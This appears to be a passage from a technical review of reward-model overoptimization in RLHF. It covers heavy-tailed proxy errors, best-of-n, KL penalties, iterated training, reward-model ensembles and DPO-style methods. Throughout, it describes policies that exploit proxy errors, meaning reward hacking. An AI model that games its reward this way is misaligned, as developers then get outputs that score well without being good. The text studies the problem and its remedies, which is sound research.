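Such a policy answers almost exactly like the reference policy, but slightly more often gives a response with an enormous proxy score. Suppose that responses scoring above t come to make up a share 10/t of its output. This adds at least 10 points to its average proxy reward. The cost in KL depends on how rare these responses were before:

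| t | Share of output above t | KL if the original share was t⁻³ (power law) | KL if the original share was e⁻ᵗ (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a power-law tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in average reward approaches zero as t grows. It stays above zero with an exponential tail because the extreme responses are so improbable to begin with. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails in general, limiting the KL divergence also limits the reward.

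This second result explains why the gold reward does not benefit. If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy can barely increase it. The average proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the gold reward stays near its starting value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the gold reward only fails to improve, which is less severe than falling below its starting value.

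The proof shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence are both more likely to keep growing, which might let the gold reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, or a penalty that developers adjust to hold KL at a target. Once KL can't increase, a policy can still earn more proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up KL for this by giving up quality elsewhere.

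Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it never makes any response more than n times as probable as before, whereas the policy in the second row of the table makes the responses above t ten million times as probable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the expected reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. For these distributions, this rules out the severe form of the problem, in which a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL.

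Heavy-tailed noise can still produce a hump, even if it is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues consider accepting only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. A moderate threshold raises the average gold reward. But if the noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward, a very high threshold mostly selects responses with a huge error, and the average gold reward returns to its starting value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that whether excessive optimization is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. Such a hump would also bend the fitted gold curve downwards and so contribute to b, although noise causes it.

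The theorem also requires extreme scores to be possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if the proxy's error always lies within an interval of width M, moving the policy by a given KL divergence changes the average error by at most M√(KL/2). For M = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, this bound is 0.1 points. The bound is weak over the KL range usually plotted. At 2 nats, or about best-of-20, it equals M, which is the most the average error could change anyway.

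### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other on a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. The Starling scores of 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. So did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens, while Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The team also searched for strings with high Starling scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points.

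Light-tailed errors make the fall in gold reward harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the KL penalty lets the gold reward grow without limit. They suggest that the independence assumption fails, because features that produce a large error may also make a response worse. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

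One of their examples shows that the error's independence from the gold reward matters even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. The gold reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the gold reward, except that it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors. The average gold reward is 0.74 among responses with proxy scores above 1, but only 0.31 among those with scores above 3.5.

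(Kwa and colleagues say that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises further. It in fact creeps up towards 1, because mediocre responses near the top of their range need a slightly smaller error to pass. Their conclusion survives, since the gold reward stays bounded where independent errors of the same kind would let it grow without limit.)

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Suppose the proxy scores of both groups follow normal distributions, with averages μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Best-of-n first helps and later harms if

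μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c.

Correct answers score higher on average, so a small sample favours them. Wrong answers vary more, so in a large enough sample the highest score probably belongs to one of them. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the averages differ by 1 point and the standard deviations by 0.3, the formula puts the turning point at about 260 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the turning point drops to about 7 samples, and if they differ by 0.2, it rises to about 270,000. The formula gives only an approximate scale, but a modest change in the spread of wrong answers could move the fall from the first few samples to far more samples than an experimenter would run. The fall also doesn't require heavy tails, since both groups have normally distributed scores.

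### When there is no hump

A proxy can be wrong about every response without making the gold reward fall, as in the earlier example where the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant. The constant is also harmless in reinforcement learning, because it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Once researchers set both starting averages to zero, the gap between the two curves disappears as well.

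Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so the shape of the gold curve depends on how the gold reward changes as the proxy ranks the reference policy's responses higher. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates this relation directly from a fixed pool of candidates to detect when a larger sample will start to lower the gold reward.

Khalaf and colleagues trace the four possible shapes of the curve to the two ends of the ranking. Their conditions concern whether the gold reward rises or falls as the proxy rank increases:

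| Gold curve as n grows | Among the lowest-ranked responses | Among the highest-ranked responses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises or stays level | Rises or stays level |
| Hump ("reward hacking") | Rises | Falls |
| Dip, then recovery ("reward grokking") | Falls | Rises |
| Decline from the start | Falls or stays level | Falls or stays level |

A larger n concentrates the selected responses at the top of the ranking. If gold reward falls as rank rises near the top, a large enough n must eventually lower the gold reward of the selected responses. The condition at the bottom of the ranking is less reliable in practice because n can't be smaller than 1. If gold reward peaks very low in the ranking, the curve can peak below n = 1, and an experimenter sees only a decline.

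Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward. This holds if the gold reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, but can fail if it changes direction more often. Suppose the gold reward is 0 in the lower half of the ranking, 1 from there up to the top 1%, 0 within the top 1%, and 1 again in the top 0.01%. The average gold reward rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 6 and falls to 0.06 at n = 500. It then rises to almost exactly 1 at n = 100,000, which an experiment that stopped at n = 500 would miss.

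The true reward can fall from the start even if the proxy's mistakes concern only common, familiar responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a second proxy for its five responses that wrongly ranks the worthless response *a* highest. Since *a* already makes up half of the output, best-of-n often selects it even when n is small. The true reward drops from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2 and to 0.05 at n = 4. The policy can move at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because always producing *a* only doubles its probability. Under the first proxy, whose worst mistakes concern rare responses, best-of-8 moves the policy 1.1 nats and more than doubles the true reward.

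## What delays or prevents the fall?

The gold reward falls once optimization favours responses that the proxy overrates. A developer can keep the policy away from those responses, which is the purpose of a KL penalty, or train a proxy that overrates fewer of them. Larger reward models help with this, and so may more preference data, fresh labels and ensembles of reward models. (Methods without a separate reward model need other remedies, such as changes to the training loss.)

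### Penalizing distance from the reference policy

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by using PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, at several penalty strengths. Stronger penalties made the KL divergence level off earlier in training, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same. They compare the effect to early stopping, because the penalty only determines how far along the gold curve a run gets.

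Stopping at the right point is still useful. The illustrative reinforcement-learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4 peaks at about 20 nats, and a penalty that lets the policy drift to 80 nats loses more than a third of the maximum gain. But a developer can't find the right penalty strength by watching the proxy reward, and stopping an unpenalized run at 20 nats would work equally well.

Penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, plausibly because the penalty discourages changes that increase KL without increasing proxy reward. The gold reward did not rise with it, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. For this reason, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs.

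They also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO already discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty. This restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, a relative of PPO that rates each response against others to the same prompt. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model. They saw no improvement from a KL penalty and left it out by default.

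A strong enough KL penalty can prevent the fall, but it may also stop the policy well short of the peak gold reward. With a single proxy reward model and a quarter of the labels wrong, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization in PPO, and this significantly reduced the final gold reward.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a KL penalty has limited effect. The penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, but the policy is still trained to maximize a faulty proxy, so the paper recommends correcting the reward itself. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs drop the KL term. Those runs aimed at better reasoning, and at least one used rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence that dropping the penalty is safe with a learned reward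 model.

The penalty is also weak because it measures KL in only one direction, averaging log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers follow some formula that the proxy overrates. A policy that gives only those answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats. It no longer gives any of the reference policy's other answers, but the penalty adds nothing further for that loss. KL in the other direction, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, would be infinite.

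*ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy in both directions while increasing the penalty in a training phase where overoptimization was emerging. The penalized direction shrank drastically and the other much more slowly, which is consistent with a policy that has collapsed onto a few shortcuts already present in the reference policy. At an extreme strength of β = 1, the penalty suppressed all changes to the policy alike, including useful ones.

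There is some evidence that a KL penalty can improve the gold curve if the reference policy changes during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. For a fixed proxy r, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is proportional to

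π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

If training converges between resets, each stage multiplies the policy by exp(r/β). After i stages the result is proportional to π_ref × exp(i r/β), which is also the best policy under a penalty of β/i measured from the original reference. Resets and a gradually weakening penalty should therefore lead to the same policy.

In the experiment, the weakening penalty did notably better than a fixed one, and resets did better still. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to their keeping the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous stage. If so, the path training takes can affect the gold reward, and Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result may apply only to a fixed penalty measured from the initial policy.

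### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them earned little gold reward. Above that threshold, more data helped every proxy, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, although they note that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be specific to their setup.

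A small dataset also means few training steps, so the threshold might have been a matter of too little training. To check, they trained on 2,000 comparisons four times over. A proxy that gives every pair even odds has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693:

| Training data | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

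Extra passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold reward at all, while four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this.

None of this gives a formula for how much optimization a dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of all responses admissible as answers. The dataset consists of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of their rewards. The reference policy also picks answers without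 regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. An optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy may not exceed K. Its gain over μ is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy can't move far enough to use everything in the data. If log(1 + 2pM) is smaller, there isn't enough data to make further movement worthwhile.

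The proof treats each term separately. For the KL term, it uses a standard inequality, which holds for any function f and any two distributions P and Q:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q)

Let P be the situation under the optimized policy, Q the situation under the reference policy, and f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy, R has nothing to do with the choice, so it is simply a normal variable and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

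gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d = √K in the earlier plots, this part of the bound is linear in d, with slope √2 σ.

For the data term, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so the expected reward of every other response remains μ. A policy can gain only by choosing well among the compared responses that suit the prompt, which number at most 2pM on average. Its gain can't exceed the expected amount by which the best of these beats μ, counted as zero if none does. The highest of N normal variables is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean. A calculation like the one for K gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) here, where the added 1 accounts for the option of choosing a response that no one has compared.

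With an invented value of p = 0.01, the data term gives these limits:

| Comparisons M | Useful KL (nats) | Equivalent best-of-n | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | n ≈ 34 | 2.3σ |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | n ≈ 330 | 3.1σ |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | n ≈ 3,300 | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | n ≈ 16,000 | 4.2σ |

Using 500 times as much data less than doubles the maximum gain. Each tenfold increase in data eventually adds about 2.3 nats of useful KL, so the number of samples worth drawing in best-of-n grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

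Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking with at most M comparisons. The policy randomly draws a few of the ranked responses that suit the prompt, with the KL budget limiting how many, and picks the highest-ranked. With 300,000 comparisons, this method ranks 774 responses, while the upper bound allows for 600,000. But the bounds depend on this number only through its logarithm, so they differ by at most a factor of about √2 when K and M are large. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same rate of growth.

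This result explains why the gold reward has a ceiling, but not why it falls. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy score of each response is its posterior mean, which is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected gold reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward. A larger KL budget only adds to the available policies, so the best attainable gold reward cannot fall. Real reward models differ from this ideal, especially on responses unlike any in their training data. A response that was never compared has a posterior mean of μ in the construction, but a real reward model may give it a very high score. Optimizing a real proxy beyond the useful KL could therefore lower the gold reward, which is why Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of around log(pM).

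### How well the data law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which they paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. Datasets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to 300,000, covering all of them. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded, for each proxy, the highest average gold reward over the values of n they tried, up to 8,192.

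They fitted these peak values with formulas of the type A + B f(M), where A and B are free constants. For the smallest proxy and clean labels, the share of variance explained was:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this proxy they don't distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels that reversed a third of the comparisons, log M fitted slightly better (R² of 0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-n). For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. When Aouad and colleagues reweighted the samples instead of using best-of-n, R² for the 4-billion-parameter proxy was 0.970 with √(log M) and 0.963 with log M.

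It is unsurprising that the two formulas fit almost equally well. As the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range the square root of log M is nearly linear in log M. If the two formulas agree at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Separating them reliably would require a much wider range of M or much less noise.

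A good fit also doesn't confirm the explanation behind the formula. The free constants absorb σ and p, so the fit tests only the shape of the dependence on M. Taken literally, the model allows almost no gain in the experiment, because the test prompts were new and their responses had hardly ever appeared in a comparison. The proxies improved by generalizing across prompts, which the model represents only through p. Each larger dataset added prompts but kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results can't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts.

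The fits also describe the peak's height but not its position, so they don't test the recommended KL budget. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy by reinforcement learning either. Their second optimization method takes the same 8,192 responses and weights each in proportion to exp(β r), where r is its proxy score and β here sets the strength of optimization. This imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but the KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, while PPO can move a policy by more than 100 nats. Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies and human preferences to future work.

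### Fresh labels between rounds of training

Collecting more comparisons of the reference policy's responses can still leave the proxy without training data on the kinds of responses an optimized policy writes. In iterated RLHF, developers train the policy for a while, collect comparisons of its new responses, train a new proxy and repeat the process. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of this iteration.

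They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps, each round covers d/k and earns

(d/k)(a − b log(d/k)).

Adding up the k rounds and using log(d/k) = log d − log k gives

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Iteration therefore adds b d log k to the gold reward compared with a single round. The a term is unchanged, so if Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients correctly, iteration doesn't reduce the damage from ordinary noise.

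The extra reward comes from the steep start of the curve, which repeats with each new proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round peaks at a reward of 1.79 when d = 4.48. If the same distance is split into four rounds of d = 1.12, each round adds 1.07, for a total of 4.28, more than twice as much. With k rounds, the peak is k times as high and k times as far away in d, because each round can continue to its own peak.

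These predictions are too optimistic to hold for large k. At a fixed total distance, the predicted reward grows with log k, so it would increase without limit as the rounds became more numerous and smaller. This happens because the formula has infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down below some minimum distance per round. They leave that minimum and their two assumptions for others to test.

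Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and most proxies had 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 pairs per round. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next and repeated nearly all runs with eight random seeds.

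Every training round improved the gold reward that the policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but the gains flattened after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold reward dropped below its starting value beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL if the policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round. Some overoptimization remained under every variant.

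The best variant trained each new proxy on all comparisons collected so far. Its advantage was largest between 50 and 200 nats. This variant combines two benefits, since the fourth proxy had four times as much data as the first and some of that data came from newer policies. The first proxy's 1,000 comparisons would have been below the threshold in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so some of the early improvement may reflect the larger dataset. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also improved greatly over the first round, even though their amount of data stayed the same.

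Wolf and colleagues' results do not directly test b d log k. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round stopped, so the distances add up. When they trained this way, the policy did worst. It overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their best runs discarded the trained policy and restarted from the original fine-tuned model with a better proxy. Those runs improved because the curve itself changed, whereas the formula assumes that a and b stay constant.

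A compromise that started each round from a mixture of the old and new weights improved steadily on average, but runs with seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. If a policy can no longer produce varied responses, a better proxy has few good ones to reward. Stopping each round early therefore matters more when the next round builds on the same policy.

To measure overoptimization, Wolf and colleagues added a second comparison to the usual gap between average scores. Every 300 training steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. They rescaled each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, which removes differences of unit and zero point. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the two sets of scores. Its square is

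average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g),

where p and p′ are proxy scores, g and g′ are gold scores, and k is a similarity function that is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the two sets have the same distribution, scores are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

The MMD can reveal differences among extreme scores that the averages hide. In all four rounds it rose again at high KL, fastest in the first. But it compares only the two distributions of scores, not the scores each response received. If the gold model scored three responses −1, 0 and 1 and the proxy scored them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions would be identical even though the proxy ranked the responses in reverse. The MMD therefore has to be read alongside the gold curve.

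### Ensembles of reward models

One early attempt to make the reward itself more reliable was to train several proxies and combine their scores. If the proxies make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them should score poorly with the others. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then used the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

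Invented scores show the difference:

| Response | Scores from five proxies | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| An answer that exploits one proxy | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| An answer that exploits all five | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The average still ranks the answer that exploits a single proxy above the good one, while the two more cautious rules rank it below. All three rules rank the last answer highest because the five proxies give it similarly high scores.

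Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no fall in the gold reward with either cautious rule, whether the labels were clean or a quarter of them were wrong. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization when labels were wrong. For proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single-proxy result by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

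Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, where the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of only 0.01 removed the rest with no noticeable loss of performance, whereas a single proxy had needed a penalty twenty times as strong. Disagreement between the proxies during training suggests why the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the average score, but only about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the average was apparently producing responses that some proxies overrated.

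Four or five proxies gave most of the benefit, which added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. An ensemble also takes less compute to train than a larger pretrained model, since developers only have to fine-tune the same model several times. But proxies that start from the same pretrained model may share weaknesses.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining the language model T5 from scratch at three sizes. At each size, they pretrained five versions that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each version five times. This let them compare *pretrain ensembles*, whose members come from different pretraining runs, with *finetune ensembles*, whose members share one pretraining run. Coste and colleagues used finetune ensembles.

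The usual training loss leaves each reward model's zero point arbitrary for every prompt, so the models' scores could not be combined without a correction. If one model's scores for a prompt all happen to be very low, the minimum is always that model's score, and taking it is no more cautious than using that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

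The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. In summarization, for example, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The reward models disagreed much more on selected responses. On the summarization and dialogue tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. When one model selected a response, models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than models from other runs did, so they apparently shared some of the selecting model's errors. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

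Pretrain ensembles resisted overoptimization better than finetune ensembles, and both did better than single reward models, but neither eliminated it. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

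This differs from Coste and colleagues' finding that cautious ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human judgements for summarization and dialogue instead of labels from a gold model, and they checked the text for specific faults. They also found that using the ensemble's lowest score generally worked worse than their other rules, including the average and the median. For PPO, they trained a separate policy at each penalty strength until it had approximately converged, while Coste and colleagues measured KL and reward throughout a single run. A policy partway through a run may not yet have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so the two kinds of curve are not strictly comparable.

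The limits of ensembles follow from a short calculation. Suppose k reward models have errors of equal variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the models' errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the variance to a fifth of s². With ρ = 0.5, it reduces the variance only to 60% of s², which is equivalent to averaging 1.7 independent models. Even infinitely many models would leave 50%, the same as two independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, where correlated members add little information. A penalty on disagreement doesn't help either, because an error that all judges share produces no disagreement.

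Iterated training also produces varied proxies, because each round trains one on different responses. Wolf and colleagues tried combining these proxies by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores brought no significant gain over using the latest proxy alone, and averaging the weights made little further difference. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they came close to training one proxy on all the data. An ensemble has to run every proxy on every response throughout policy training, so a single proxy is preferable when the two perform equally well.

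## Do direct preference methods trace the same curve?

The remedies described so far apply when developers train a reward model and then optimize against it. *Direct preference methods* skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves, usually without generating new responses from the policy during training. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, and similar methods include Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). Policies trained with these methods also improve and then get worse as they move away from the reference policy, but the evidence that they follow the formula for reinforcement learning is weak.

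### Training on pairs

As with reference resets, the starting point is that the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If Z(x) is the number to divide by so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1, solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Any policy is therefore the best one for some reward function, which can be read off from its probabilities. The first term on the right is the policy's *implicit reward*. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, that leaves the margin

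m = β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

Direct methods adjust the policy to minimize the average of g(m) over the dataset, where g is a convex function. The choice of g distinguishes the three methods:

| Method | g(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
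| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model, and a larger margin always lowers it. IPO aims for a margin of exactly 1 and pushes back if the policy overshoots. SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. (The original SLiC also includes a supervised training term, which the comparisons below leave out.)

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and every margin is zero. To reach a margin of 1 with β = 0.1, the policy must increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference policy, as a weak KL penalty does in reinforcement learning.

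Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, prove that the policy that minimizes the direct loss is the same one a developer would get by training a reward model with the same g and then maximizing its score under the KL penalty. The gold curves could still differ, because the theorem covers only the optimum and a gold curve plots the policies that training passes through on the way.

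### Only the gold line is left

Direct preference methods have no separate proxy, so there is no obvious proxy curve to plot. The implicit reward can't serve as the proxy because its average over the policy's own responses is, by the definition of KL, β times the KL divergence. Plotted against d, it is always the parabola βd². With β = 0.1, a policy with a KL divergence of 20 nats has an average implicit reward of 2, regardless of the quality of its answers. Researchers therefore usually plot only a gold score, which leaves no proxy-gold gap to measure.

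The points on these plots also tend to come from several training runs with different values of β, measured at one or more stages. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, by contrast, a single run produced a whole curve.

Some researchers doubt that the decline in direct methods is reward-model overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes it to overfitting, in which a policy fits its training pairs too closely and generalizes worse. Direct methods don't use a reward model to score newly generated responses, so the policy can't exploit errors in those scores. In the paper's comparison, DPO did better than PPO, which overoptimized severely.

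### Win rates on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which contains about 92,000 pairs of summaries with human preferences. They first fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the task, then trained each for one pass over the pairs. They tested three losses and seven values of β at each model size, for 63 combinations in total.

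GPT-4 Turbo served as the gold standard. For each of 256 held-out posts, it compared the policy's summary with the one in the dataset, with their order randomized. The win rate is the share of posts for which it chose the policy's summary. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring points are weak evidence compared with the pattern across many runs.

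For all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. With a small β, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first 25% of the training pass, after which the win rate declined while the KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the pass is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

Such an early fall is hard to explain as memorization, because the policy trains on each pair only once during the first pass, so any overfitting would be of an unusual kind.

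Smaller models did worse. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further in KL, reached lower win rates and began to overoptimize almost immediately. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affects where the gold reward peaks, but they kept the proxy fixed while they enlarged the policy. In a direct method, a larger policy also means a larger implicit reward model, so the effect of size here may correspond to their finding that larger reward models are more robust.

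IPO generally stayed at a lower KL divergence than DPO and SLiC for the same β and seemed less prone to overoptimization. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

### Warning signs that failed

A policy trained on pairs can also act as a classifier by predicting that people will prefer the response with the higher implicit reward. Developers can measure its accuracy on held-out comparisons without a judge, so it would be a convenient signal for when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

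The average of log(π/π_ref) over held-out preferred summaries did track the hump in win rate. Because the reference policy had been fine-tuned on preferred summaries, this average is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), where the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. The average typically falls during training, so the policy makes even the preferred summaries less probable. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this divergence, it again rose before falling. Some loss of probability on preferred responses therefore accompanied real improvement, and the loss alone did not show that the policy was getting worse.

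They also tested whether longer summaries explained the decline. A version of DPO that corrects for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it did not remove the hump and may have made it worse. Response length explained more of the variation in log ratios for smaller models and for models held closer to the reference policy. They suggest that policies with little capacity, or those held close to the reference policy, rely more on simple features.

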